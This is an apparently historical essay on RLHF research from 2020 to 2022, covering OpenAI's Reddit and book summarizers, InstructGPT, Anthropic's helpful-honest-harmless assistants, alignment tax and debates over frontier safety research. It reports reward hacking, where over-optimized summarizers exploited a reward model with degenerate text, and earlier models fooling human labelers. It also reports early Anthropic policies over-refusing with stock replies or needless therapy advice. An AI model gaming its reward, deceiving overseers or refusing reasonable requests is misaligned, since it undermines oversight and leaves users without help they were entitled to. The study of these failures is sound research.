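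The plan to build quickly and release slowly did not last long at OpenAI, which announced a commercial service for GPT-3 in June 2020. Hao reports that Amodei and others felt Altman had let them believe they had a say in this decision when he had already made it. Such disagreements contributed to their departure.

### Does safety research need the strongest models?

The historical claim rests on a general view that Anthropic's founders still hold, that researchers can't make powerful AI safe without working on powerful AI. Amodei argued for this view in his 2023 interview with Patel by looking at which safety methods had worked at all. His main example was debate, which he thought required models as capable as the best of 2023, and even more capable ones for some topics.

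He thought inventing a method was a very small part of the work. Naming a problem and suggesting a solution is easy, but researchers learn how the solution fails only by trying it, and they usually find several failures they had not imagined. For the same reason, he wouldn't accept a confident prediction that a method could never work on more advanced systems, or assume that a method that worked on current models would keep working.

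Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) added reasons specific to the most advanced models. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers could not study them in weaker models. Safety methods may also behave differently as models grow. And if large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to make AI safer could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

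The early history of RLHF gives good reason to doubt that all safety research needs the strongest models. In small systems that played games or controlled simulated robots, OpenAI and DeepMind found reward hacking, over-optimization and a way of fooling labelers. None of these findings required the strongest model of its day, and later researchers could reproduce them cheaply.

The scaling laws are an example of learning about large models from small ones. Researchers could use the same approach for safety by training a series of small models to see whether a fault gets better or worse with size. This would work less well for faults that appear suddenly, which are the ones Anthropic is most worried about.

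Amodei granted that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, was perhaps the one area where researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models. But he pointed out that OpenAI had recently used very powerful models to help explain weaker ones, and said Anthropic had found this useful too. Three years earlier, he had not expected interpretability to depend so much on scale. His example shows that strong models are useful for doing interpretability research, though the model being studied can still be small.

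Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the need for a sufficiently capable model with the need for the newest one. Testing debate requires a model that can argue coherently, and since none existed in 2018, someone had to build one. Researchers can then keep testing debate with that model for years, even after stronger models appear. But research on dangers that exist only in the newest systems always requires those systems. The need for a sufficiently capable model is a fairly good reason for the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, but only the need for the newest models supports staying at the frontier indefinitely.

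Safety researchers who need a strong model also don't have to build it themselves if they can study one that someone else has trained. That was less practical in 2019. Hao notes that doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten chips a luxury, and OpenAI was withholding its largest model, so a safety researcher who wanted to work with a strong model more or less had to join a company that made them. When Patel asked what Anthropic would do if it could no longer afford to stay at the frontier, Amodei said that it could work with less advanced models, but he doubted that it would learn enough, or learn it fast enough. He also thought it would have less influence on other companies.

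A more serious objection is that the argument can justify building the systems people are afraid of. If the worst dangers appear only in the most capable systems, building one to study it also creates the danger. The argument also gives no point at which to stop, because each new model leaves open what the next one will be like. Rivals can use the same argument, and if several companies each decide that safety requires them to be at the frontier, together they will push the frontier forward. Whether RLHF itself had this effect became a separate dispute after ChatGPT.

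Amodei told Patel that staying at the frontier involved trade-offs, which he believed were worth accepting. He also said that companies or governments might eventually decide to scale more slowly, and that Anthropic would support that decision. Developers can also build a model and hold it back, as he had urged OpenAI to do with GPT-3. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so the delay probably cost Anthropic sales without preventing the race.

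Anthropic's co-founders also describe an attempt to limit how far the argument for scaling could be taken. In late 2022 one of them, probably Amodei, discussed with Christiano whether developers should cap the size of models until they had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed odd because someone would eventually have to lift it, so they replaced it with a series of thresholds. At each one, a developer would test what its model could do and adopt stricter safeguards before going further. They wanted an outside party to design the scheme because other companies would be less likely to copy a rival's policy, so Christiano designed it. Anthropic announced its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, within a month or two of his. A company can change thresholds it wrote itself, and OpenAI had none when it decided how large to make GPT-3.

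## 2020 to 2021: summarization with larger models and better labels

Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 project ended with a summarizer that labelers liked but the researchers did not. OpenAI tried again the next year. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the Reddit posts, the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty, but used larger language models and reorganised the labelling. Christiano led the team, as Irving had left for DeepMind, and Amodei and Radford were again co-authors.

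A summarizer that makes up a fact does little harm, and anyone who reads the original can spot the mistake. Stiennon and colleagues worked on the method partly because they expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

### Larger models and a separate value network

The new models had the same design as GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, about 1.7 times and nearly nine times as many as the 2019 model. Each policy started from a supervised model trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts. The researchers kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would affect the judgements less.

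They also changed PPO's value function, which revises its prediction after every token even though the reward model scores only the finished summary.

In 2019, a single network both wrote the text and made the value function's predictions. These predictions are poor early in training, and correcting them can damage parameters that the policy uses to write. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave the value function its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model and so could already evaluate summaries to some extent. In their tests, separate networks reached a higher reward than a shared one but used more memory.

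### Training the labelers

The researchers collected labels in large batches instead of during training, as Ziegler and colleagues had planned to do. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on every label collected so far. By the end they had 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than the 2019 project had used for each summarization task.

About 80 contractors worked on the project, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. They came from the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. Before hiring most of them, the researchers made many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early labelers, and wrote instructions from what they learned. New labelers went through paid training in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were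 fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

Labelers read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. It also took time, but the labelers earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, so they had less reason to rush. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours, or on video calls. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's tasks came from a common pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with the others, give feedback, and dismiss the weakest labelers.

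On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. In 2019, researchers had agreed with each other on Reddit summaries much more often than with labelers, and that gap had now closed. The 2019 figures are not directly comparable with these, because labelers then chose among four summaries instead of two.

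Much of the remaining disagreement came from the difficulty of the task. In one pair of summaries, the first said that a bride was having doubts about trying on wedding dresses, which she had not quite said, and the second was accurate but missed the point of her post. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95 percent when they had discussed a comparison.

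### Better summaries from a smaller model

Stiennon and colleagues measured each model by how often labelers preferred its summary to the one the Reddit user had written. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won about 70 percent of the time. Labelers gave 45 percent of its summaries a perfect score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23 percent of the users' own summaries.

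Some of the gain came from length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write close to the limit. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated that the larger model would win about 65 percent of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

The new models did not have the copying problem that spoiled the 2019 summaries. In the larger feedback model's summaries, 46 percent of the pairs of adjacent words also appeared in the post in the same order, slightly less than the 49 percent for the supervised model of the same size.

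Beating Reddit users' summaries is also a modest standard. One reviewer in the peer reviews published as NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) described such reference summaries as usually noisy, and OpenAI said its models had probably not reached human level. The people who judged the final summaries seem to have come from the same pool as those who trained the models, which Ziegler and colleagues had warned against. The risk was smaller here because the researchers checked a sample of the final judgements and agreed with 73 percent of them, about as often as labelers agreed with one another.

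### Transfer to news articles

The researchers then had the Reddit models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretraining only | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Imitating Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 4.86 | 5.25 |

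A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the news sites' own summaries scored 5.40, and those summaries scored 5.54. The larger feedback model scored close to both with summaries a little over half as long. More than half the Reddit posts in its training set came from a forum on relationships, so this is good evidence that it had learned something about summarizing in general and not only about Reddit.

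The first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, higher than any model. Labelers in 2019 had shown the same preference, which looked like a shortcut, so this time the researchers examined 143 articles. They found 20 on which labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the news site's summary. In 13 of the 20, the site's summary left out a key point, often because it was written for someone who had already read the headline. In 10, it contained information not in the article. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably. The 2019 labelers may therefore have sometimes preferred the opening sentences because the news summaries were flawed, not because they were being lazy.

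### What the reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and tested how often each one predicted a labeler's choice on new pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. Over the full ranges tested, that amounts to about 3 points from more data and 11 points from larger models. Trained on all 64,000 comparisons, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as a single person predicting another's choice.

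The larger reward model did better than the smaller one on some tests but worse on another. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the correct version higher about 93 percent of the time, and the larger model did so about 97 percent of the time. The smaller model also tended to score a summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model usually avoided this mistake. But it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the smaller model.

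Both reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time.

### When more training made summaries worse

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues saw Atari agents exploit a fixed reward model. Stiennon and colleagues looked for the same effect in text by training several policies against one fixed reward model, each with a different KL penalty, so that some were optimized more strongly for its score than others. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with those written by Reddit users.

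When the summarization model was trained lightly against the reward model, labelers liked its summaries more as the reward model's scores rose. With further training, the scores kept rising but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the summaries with the highest scores were the ones labelers liked least. OpenAI found that quality peaked when the predicted reward roughly matched that of the best 1 percent of summaries by Reddit users.

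The most heavily trained policy turned a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics into a summary beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and an unpaid share of the rent used much the same words. Each described someone as stubborn or obsessive, included three question marks in a row, and said the writer wanted to change a "policy" or some behaviour, often while begging for help. The summaries usually still conveyed the gist of the post. Labelers had probably never seen such text during training, so the reward model had no examples of it labeled as bad.

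This policy's KL divergence from the supervised model was about 250. Spread over a 48-token summary, that makes each token about 180 times as likely as under the supervised model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 18, making each token about 1.5 times as likely. The final reward model was also trained on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained on the earlier reward model, so labelers could mark down some of the earlier model's mistakes.

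The same decline can occur without reinforcement learning. In a method called best-of-N, the supervised model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The resulting KL divergence is

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is about 3.2 when N is 64. Selecting more summaries this way raises the score while moving much less far from the original model than PPO does. Yet Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries from the two methods were about equally good when their average scores were equal. This suggests that over-optimization comes from pushing the score too high and not from a peculiarity of PPO. When they used best-of-N to maximise ROUGE, the older measure based on shared words, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

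### Was it size or labels?

The 2020 summaries were much better than those of 2019, but the researchers had changed the models, the labelers, the schedule, the value function and the selection of posts all at once. No one trained the new models on the old labels, or ran RLHF on the 2019 model with the new labels. Either experiment would have shown much more clearly which changes caused the improvement.

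Some comparisons within the 2020 project do isolate model size. The two feedback models used the same labels and nearly the same training procedure, and labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to those written by Reddit users about nine percentage points more often than they preferred the smaller model's. The gain could have come from the policy, the reward model or the value function, because the researchers enlarged all three together. On news articles, the same increase in size raised the feedback models' rating by 0.39 points and the supervised models' by 0.15. Training on feedback added more than size did, 0.60 points for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger. Longer summaries received higher ratings, and I estimate that length accounts for between a quarter and a half of the 0.84-point gain.

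The larger feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer than the supervised model's. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 to 0.87 points higher, depending on the model, so the difference in length corresponds to roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Model size explains little of the change since 2019. The smaller feedback model had only 1.7 times as many parameters as the 2019 model, and based on the trend for reward models, an increase of that size adds just over one percentage point of accuracy. The newer model was also pretrained differently, on 200 to 300 billion tokens of text, so the parameter counts may understate how much better it was as a language model. But a more accurate reward model would not have stopped the copying, because the 2019 labelers preferred copied sentences.

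The clearest evidence about the labels comes from how labelers rated the opening sentences of Reddit posts. In 2019, labelers almost always preferred these sentences to the user's own summary, but in 2020 the sentences scored poorly. For the 2020 test, the researchers had removed some of the worst user summaries and used two opening sentences instead of three, but neither change seems large enough to explain the reversal. The new labelers were judging by a different standard, much closer to the researchers' own.

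Once labelers understood the task, further cleaning of the labels helped little. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the researchers usually preferred to spend the same money on three separate comparisons. Discarding labels that people were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and excluding the labelers who agreed least with others did not help. Better labels helped most by correcting what the model was learning to do, and larger models then did it better.

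The supervised models had learned from whatever Reddit users wrote, while the feedback models had learned from trained labelers, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of who supplied the data. A fair test would have required paying the same labelers to write summaries for a supervised model to imitate, which Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford. Their labels had already taken thousands of hours. OpenAI's next summarization project ran a version of this test.

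### Summarizing whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) took on a task that is harder for people to check than summarizing Reddit posts. A labeler can read a Reddit post in a minute or two, but the book labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presented the work as a test of alignment techniques for tasks that are difficult or slow to evaluate. The work drew on the 2018 proposals of amplification and recursive reward modeling, which OpenAI had previously tried only on simple puzzles.

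The system used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, which could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gave roughly 200 passages for an average book. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, and the process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. At each step the model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context for the story so far.

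People trained the model at each level by first writing summaries for it to imitate and then comparing pairs of its summaries. Labelers working on the final summary read the model's summaries of the large sections instead of the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that a demonstration or comparison based on the whole book would have taken more than 50 times as long.

The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. This mattered because GPT-3 could answer questions about older books surprisingly well without a summary. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and over 15 percent scored a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these ratings too. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human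 ones, and they often read like a list of events.

The 175-billion-parameter model did significantly better with human feedback than with imitation alone, while the 6-billion-parameter model improved less. Feedback seems to have helped the larger model more, although the evidence comes from one task and two model sizes.

Wu and colleagues also ran the test that was missing in 2020, comparing training on feedback with training on more demonstrations from the same labelers. They used the 6-billion-parameter model and passages from the start of each book. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. It also needed less labelling, about 1,400 hours against 2,200, because a comparison took about 1.8 minutes and a demonstration 6.5. Better writing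 by the labelers therefore could not explain the advantage of feedback, which appeared only once the model had become fairly good by imitation.

### How far the labelers could oversee a book

Splitting the book saved labelers' time but hid mistakes from them. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next level, who saw only the summary, would have had no reason to object. Summaries could likewise lose a detail that becomes important only at the end of a mystery, or a resentment that builds through many small remarks.

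In this experiment, an assistant's mistakes led to larger ones in the next system, a possibility Leike and colleagues had raised in 2018. Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level, and labelers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on every level of the book did no better than training on the first section alone, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suggested several causes, including noisy comparisons at the higher levels and a possible bug, but could not explain the drop.

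In an Alignment Forum discussion titled *Summarizing books with human feedback*, someone writing as a member of the team called the project "a first experiment in doing recursive oversight". The important result for safety was that the amount of human labelling did not have to grow in proportion to the length of the book. If people can't judge a task directly and can't divide it up, developers will have to train on whatever is easy to measure, which brings back the problem of the racing boat. The same writer thought the team should probably have gone straight to more flexible ways of dividing the work, such as letting the model summarizing a later chapter ask who a character is and having a model that has read the earlier chapters answer. The writer added that it is hard to practise overseeing systems more capable than people when the available systems are less capable than people at almost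 everything.

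## 2021 to 2022: general assistants, and how the effect of RLHF changed with model size

Unlike the summarizers of 2019 to 2021, which each did one job, a general assistant has to handle whatever a user types, from a request for a poem to a question about computer code. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained such assistants of several sizes on human judgements in 2021 and 2022, and their results appear to conflict. At OpenAI, fine-tuning with human feedback improved a small model so much that labelers preferred it to a model more than 100 times larger. At Anthropic, RLHF made small models worse at standard tests.

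### Helpful, honest and harmless

Anthropic's work on assistants began without reinforcement learning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for details it needs, and suggests a better approach if the request is misguided. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence. It also doesn't imply that it has abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight, just because people in its training text have them. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

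Askell and colleagues chose these words because they are simple and memorable, but admitted that they are also ambiguous. People and cultures differ on what counts as harm, and when a user asks for help with something harmful, being helpful to the user conflicts with being harmless to others. They thought most earlier alignment research had studied narrow systems or pure theory. In their view, researchers had good reason for this when no general and capable AI existed to work on, but no longer did now that there were large language models.

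The researchers trained seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. The simplest way to make these models act as assistants was to give them a prompt, a piece of text that the model reads before the user's message. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The prompt still improved the models' choices on a set of about 200 questions, including those about harm, and larger models tended to do better with it.

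The prompt also made some models less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. On two tests of writing Python code, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear relation to model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did, so small differences on tests like this don't mean much.

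Contractors also compared the models in conversation about 6,000 times. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters and then hardly changed. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally good, and blamed their similar ratings on the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

### Learning from rankings

A prompt can only bring out behaviour the model has already learned to imitate. Askell and colleagues therefore studied whether a reward model learns more from examples of good and bad behaviour than a model that imitates only the good ones. They trained both kinds on the same pairs, then used each to pick the better of two new outputs, based on the reward model's score or the imitating model's average probability per token.

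The reward models did much better on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree, and their advantage often grew with model size. One of these tasks used the comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The two methods performed about equally well on six tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as judging whether a piece of code passes its tests.

A developer who relies on imitation must either train on only the best examples, which leaves little data, or teach the model to copy mediocre ones. A reward model can learn from comparing two mediocre summaries, as long as one is better than the other. Helpfulness is a matter of degree, like the quality of a summary, so this advantage was encouraging for RLHF. Askell and colleagues had not yet tried the reinforcement learning step, but they expected its results to improve roughly in line with the reward model.

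Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers first trained the reward models on millions of pairs from public websites, including answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other users had reversed as suspected vandalism. When only 500 human comparisons were available for a new task, this extra training helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones.

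### InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 customers often wanted it to follow instructions, but it had only learned to continue text. When someone asked the largest version, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on requests like this and called the result InstructGPT. Leike, by then at OpenAI, led the team with Ryan Lowe, and Christiano was a co-author.

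They hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three stages:

1. Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The policy practised on about 31,000 customer prompts, using PPO and the reward model's scores.

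A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of four gives six. Each answer appears in several comparisons, so when the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model was trained on the same answers repeatedly and began to memorise them in a single pass through the data. The researchers fixed this by averaging the Bradley-Terry loss over all the comparisons from one prompt and treating the result as one example.

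The policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but all three used the same reward model, which had 6 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters took a lot of compute to run and were often unstable in training. Using one reward model also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was first given some examples of following instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

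A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Because the original prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and found similar preferences.

The final training run for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for requests from OpenAI's customers, spending on alignment was more cost-effective at the time than spending on a larger model. By this measure, RLHF was useful even on models smaller than GPT-3.

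Comparing the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the 175-billion-parameter one overstates the effect of RLHF alone, because the small model was also trained to imitate the labelers' own answers and learned from a reward model more than four times its size. At a given size, imitation alone produced better answers than GPT-3 prompted with examples, and RLHF improved them further.

The preferences came from a narrow group. Most of the labelers who answered a survey were under 35 and came from the United States or Asia. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with these labelers, the researchers who instructed them, and, indirectly, OpenAI's customers. They did not claim to have aligned it with human values more broadly.

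During training, labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT therefore usually followed instructions even if this could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues considered perhaps its greatest limitation. When they asked it for biased and offensive text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did.

### What the training cost in ability

Ouyang and colleagues also found an alignment tax, and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning step. The table gives the change in each model's test score, on a 100-point scale, compared with GPT-3 of the same size. Each prompt included a few solved examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading, the translation test is from French to English, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description.

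| Test | Original text mixed in? | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD | No | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| SQuAD | Yes | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP | No | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| DROP | Yes | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Translation | No | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |
| Translation | Yes | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | No | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

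Without the original text, the largest model lost the most on all four tests, so size alone did not prevent the loss. Including that text removed most of the loss, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before.

The mixing works by adding a term to the quantity that training maximises:

average of [r − β ln(π/ρ)] over the policy's answers + γ × average of ln π(x) over passages x from the original text

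The first part is the reward from the 2019 work, with its KL penalty. Here ρ is the probability under the model trained by imitation. The second part falls if the policy gives ordinary text a lower probability, as it would if it were forgetting its pretraining. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages of pretraining text for every practice answer.

Strengthening the KL penalty would have been simpler, but raising its coefficient, β, to 100 times the usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model never fully removed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and the reward fell sharply. The losses probably persisted because the penalty applies only to the answers the policy writes for customers, so it does not measure changes in the policy's predictions on other kinds of text.

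The alignment tax matters for safety because developers might choose an unaligned model if it is better at the tasks they care about. Ouyang and colleagues therefore considered the small remaining losses in their models' performance good news for RLHF.

### Anthropic's seven sizes

A month later, Anthropic described its own RLHF assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The paper used the same seven model sizes as Askell and colleagues, so its smallest model had one hundredth as many parameters as OpenAI's smallest.

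The researchers started with models that had absorbed the long prompt through context distillation, instead of asking people to write example answers. Context distillation trains a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it gave with it. This differs from fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt. For example, a model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model distilled on that list expects a new text to begin with 64, while a model fine-tuned on it does not.

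Crowdworkers then held conversations with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke the assistant into doing harm, for example by asking it to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models. Towards the end, they retrained the assistant roughly every week and collected new comparisons of its replies.

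OpenAI had trained its labelers to share the researchers' standards. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what helpful and harmful meant, and selected them for how well they wrote rather than how they judged. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time. Crowdworkers still much preferred the assistant after RLHF to the one before it, so shared standards may matter less when people judge replies to their own requests.

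Bai and colleagues measured ability by averaging the results of seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. When the models saw no solved examples, RLHF lowered the scores of the smaller models, a loss the researchers called severe. It raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, and the researchers called these gains an "alignment bonus". When the models did see solved examples, the two largest did about as well as before RLHF.

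RLHF on ordinary conversation also made small coding models worse at programming and large ones better, although the human comparisons used for training contained hardly any code. The gains were modest, and giving the original 52-billion-parameter coding model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the difference between small and large models. The crowdworkers had judged replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models had been trained on little text like that produced by much smaller models. The multiple-choice questions also listed the possible answers, a format that raises large models' scores and lowers those of small models. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this could make an improvement look more sudden than it was.

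Anthropic's results for large models also differ somewhat from OpenAI's. RLHF raised the HellaSwag score of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, but RLHF without pretraining text mixed in lowered the score of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. The companies used different pretrained models, data and starting points, and either company's recipe could explain the difference. The evidence that large models avoid the alignment tax therefore comes from Anthropic's recipe, or from OpenAI's with an extra term to prevent the tax.

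### How a small model can gain and lose at once

OpenAI's best-known result was about which answers labelers preferred, while Anthropic's results for small models were about how many test questions the models answered correctly. Both companies saw models improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

At OpenAI, the 1.3-billion-parameter model whose RLHF training left out the original pretraining text lost nearly 11 points on SQuAD, but labelers preferred its answers to those of the largest GPT-3. At Anthropic, crowdworkers preferred small models' replies after RLHF, even for models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, more than fifty times smaller than the largest. This surprised Bai and colleagues because the reward models had learned from text written by much larger models.

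The companies also made different comparisons. OpenAI compared a small fine-tuned model with a large one that wasn't fine-tuned, while Anthropic compared each model with itself before RLHF. The small InstructGPT was still less capable than the large GPT-3, scoring 56 percent on the HellaSwag benchmark to GPT-3's 79 percent. But it had learned to try to do what the user asked, and a user who asks for a story is better served by a plain attempt at one than by a fluent list of writing assignments.

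Most of OpenAI's customers also used its models for tasks that the public tests do not measure. About 57 percent of their prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent asked for classification or the answer to a question. Public tests favour classification and question answering because a program can mark the results.

Some abilities still depended heavily on model size, and fine-tuning made little difference to them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 succeeded 1 percent of the time with about 350 million parameters and 38.5 percent of the time with 175 billion. InstructGPT, which was fine-tuned, succeeded 1.6 and 35.6 percent of the time at the same sizes.

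In Anthropic's experiments, the effect of RLHF on crowdworkers' preferences was much the same across model sizes, even though its effect on test scores changed from a loss to a gain. Bai and colleagues connected this with a regularity in their training runs:

gain in reward ≈ c × √KL

KL is the divergence between the policy and the model it started from, and c is a constant, so doubling the gain in reward requires four times the divergence. This is expected if RLHF makes only small changes to a model, because when a policy changes by a small amount d, its reward changes in proportion to d but the divergence grows in proportion to d². The value of c was roughly the same for policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model. A developer might therefore use a small model to predict how much RLHF will improve a larger one. The researchers also wondered whether RLHF in this range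 teaches new skills or mainly makes a model use the ones it has, but they did not claim to know.

These results are mostly about the size of the policy, but the size of the reward model has a separate effect. When Anthropic trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, the small policies did worse than they did with a larger reward model, and eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

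Bai and colleagues also tested for over-optimization by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. In their main example, the two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training scored the answers too highly. Larger reward models were less prone to this. InstructGPT's success at 1.3 billion parameters is therefore good evidence that a small policy can benefit from RLHF, but weaker evidence that a laboratory with only small models could have trained such a policy.

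### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The easiest way for an assistant to avoid harm is to refuse requests, but refusing reasonable ones makes it unhelpful. Bai and colleagues found that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was strong enough to distort reward models' predictions. Models trained only on comparisons for helpfulness identified the less harmful reply much less often than chance, and those trained only on comparisons for harmlessness were just as bad at identifying the more helpful one.

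Some of the researchers' early policies gave exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers traced this to an imbalance in training. A policy can score well on harmful requests simply by learning to reply with something like "I can't answer that", but being helpful takes many different skills. These policies had therefore been trained too far on harmlessness while they still had much to learn about helpfulness.

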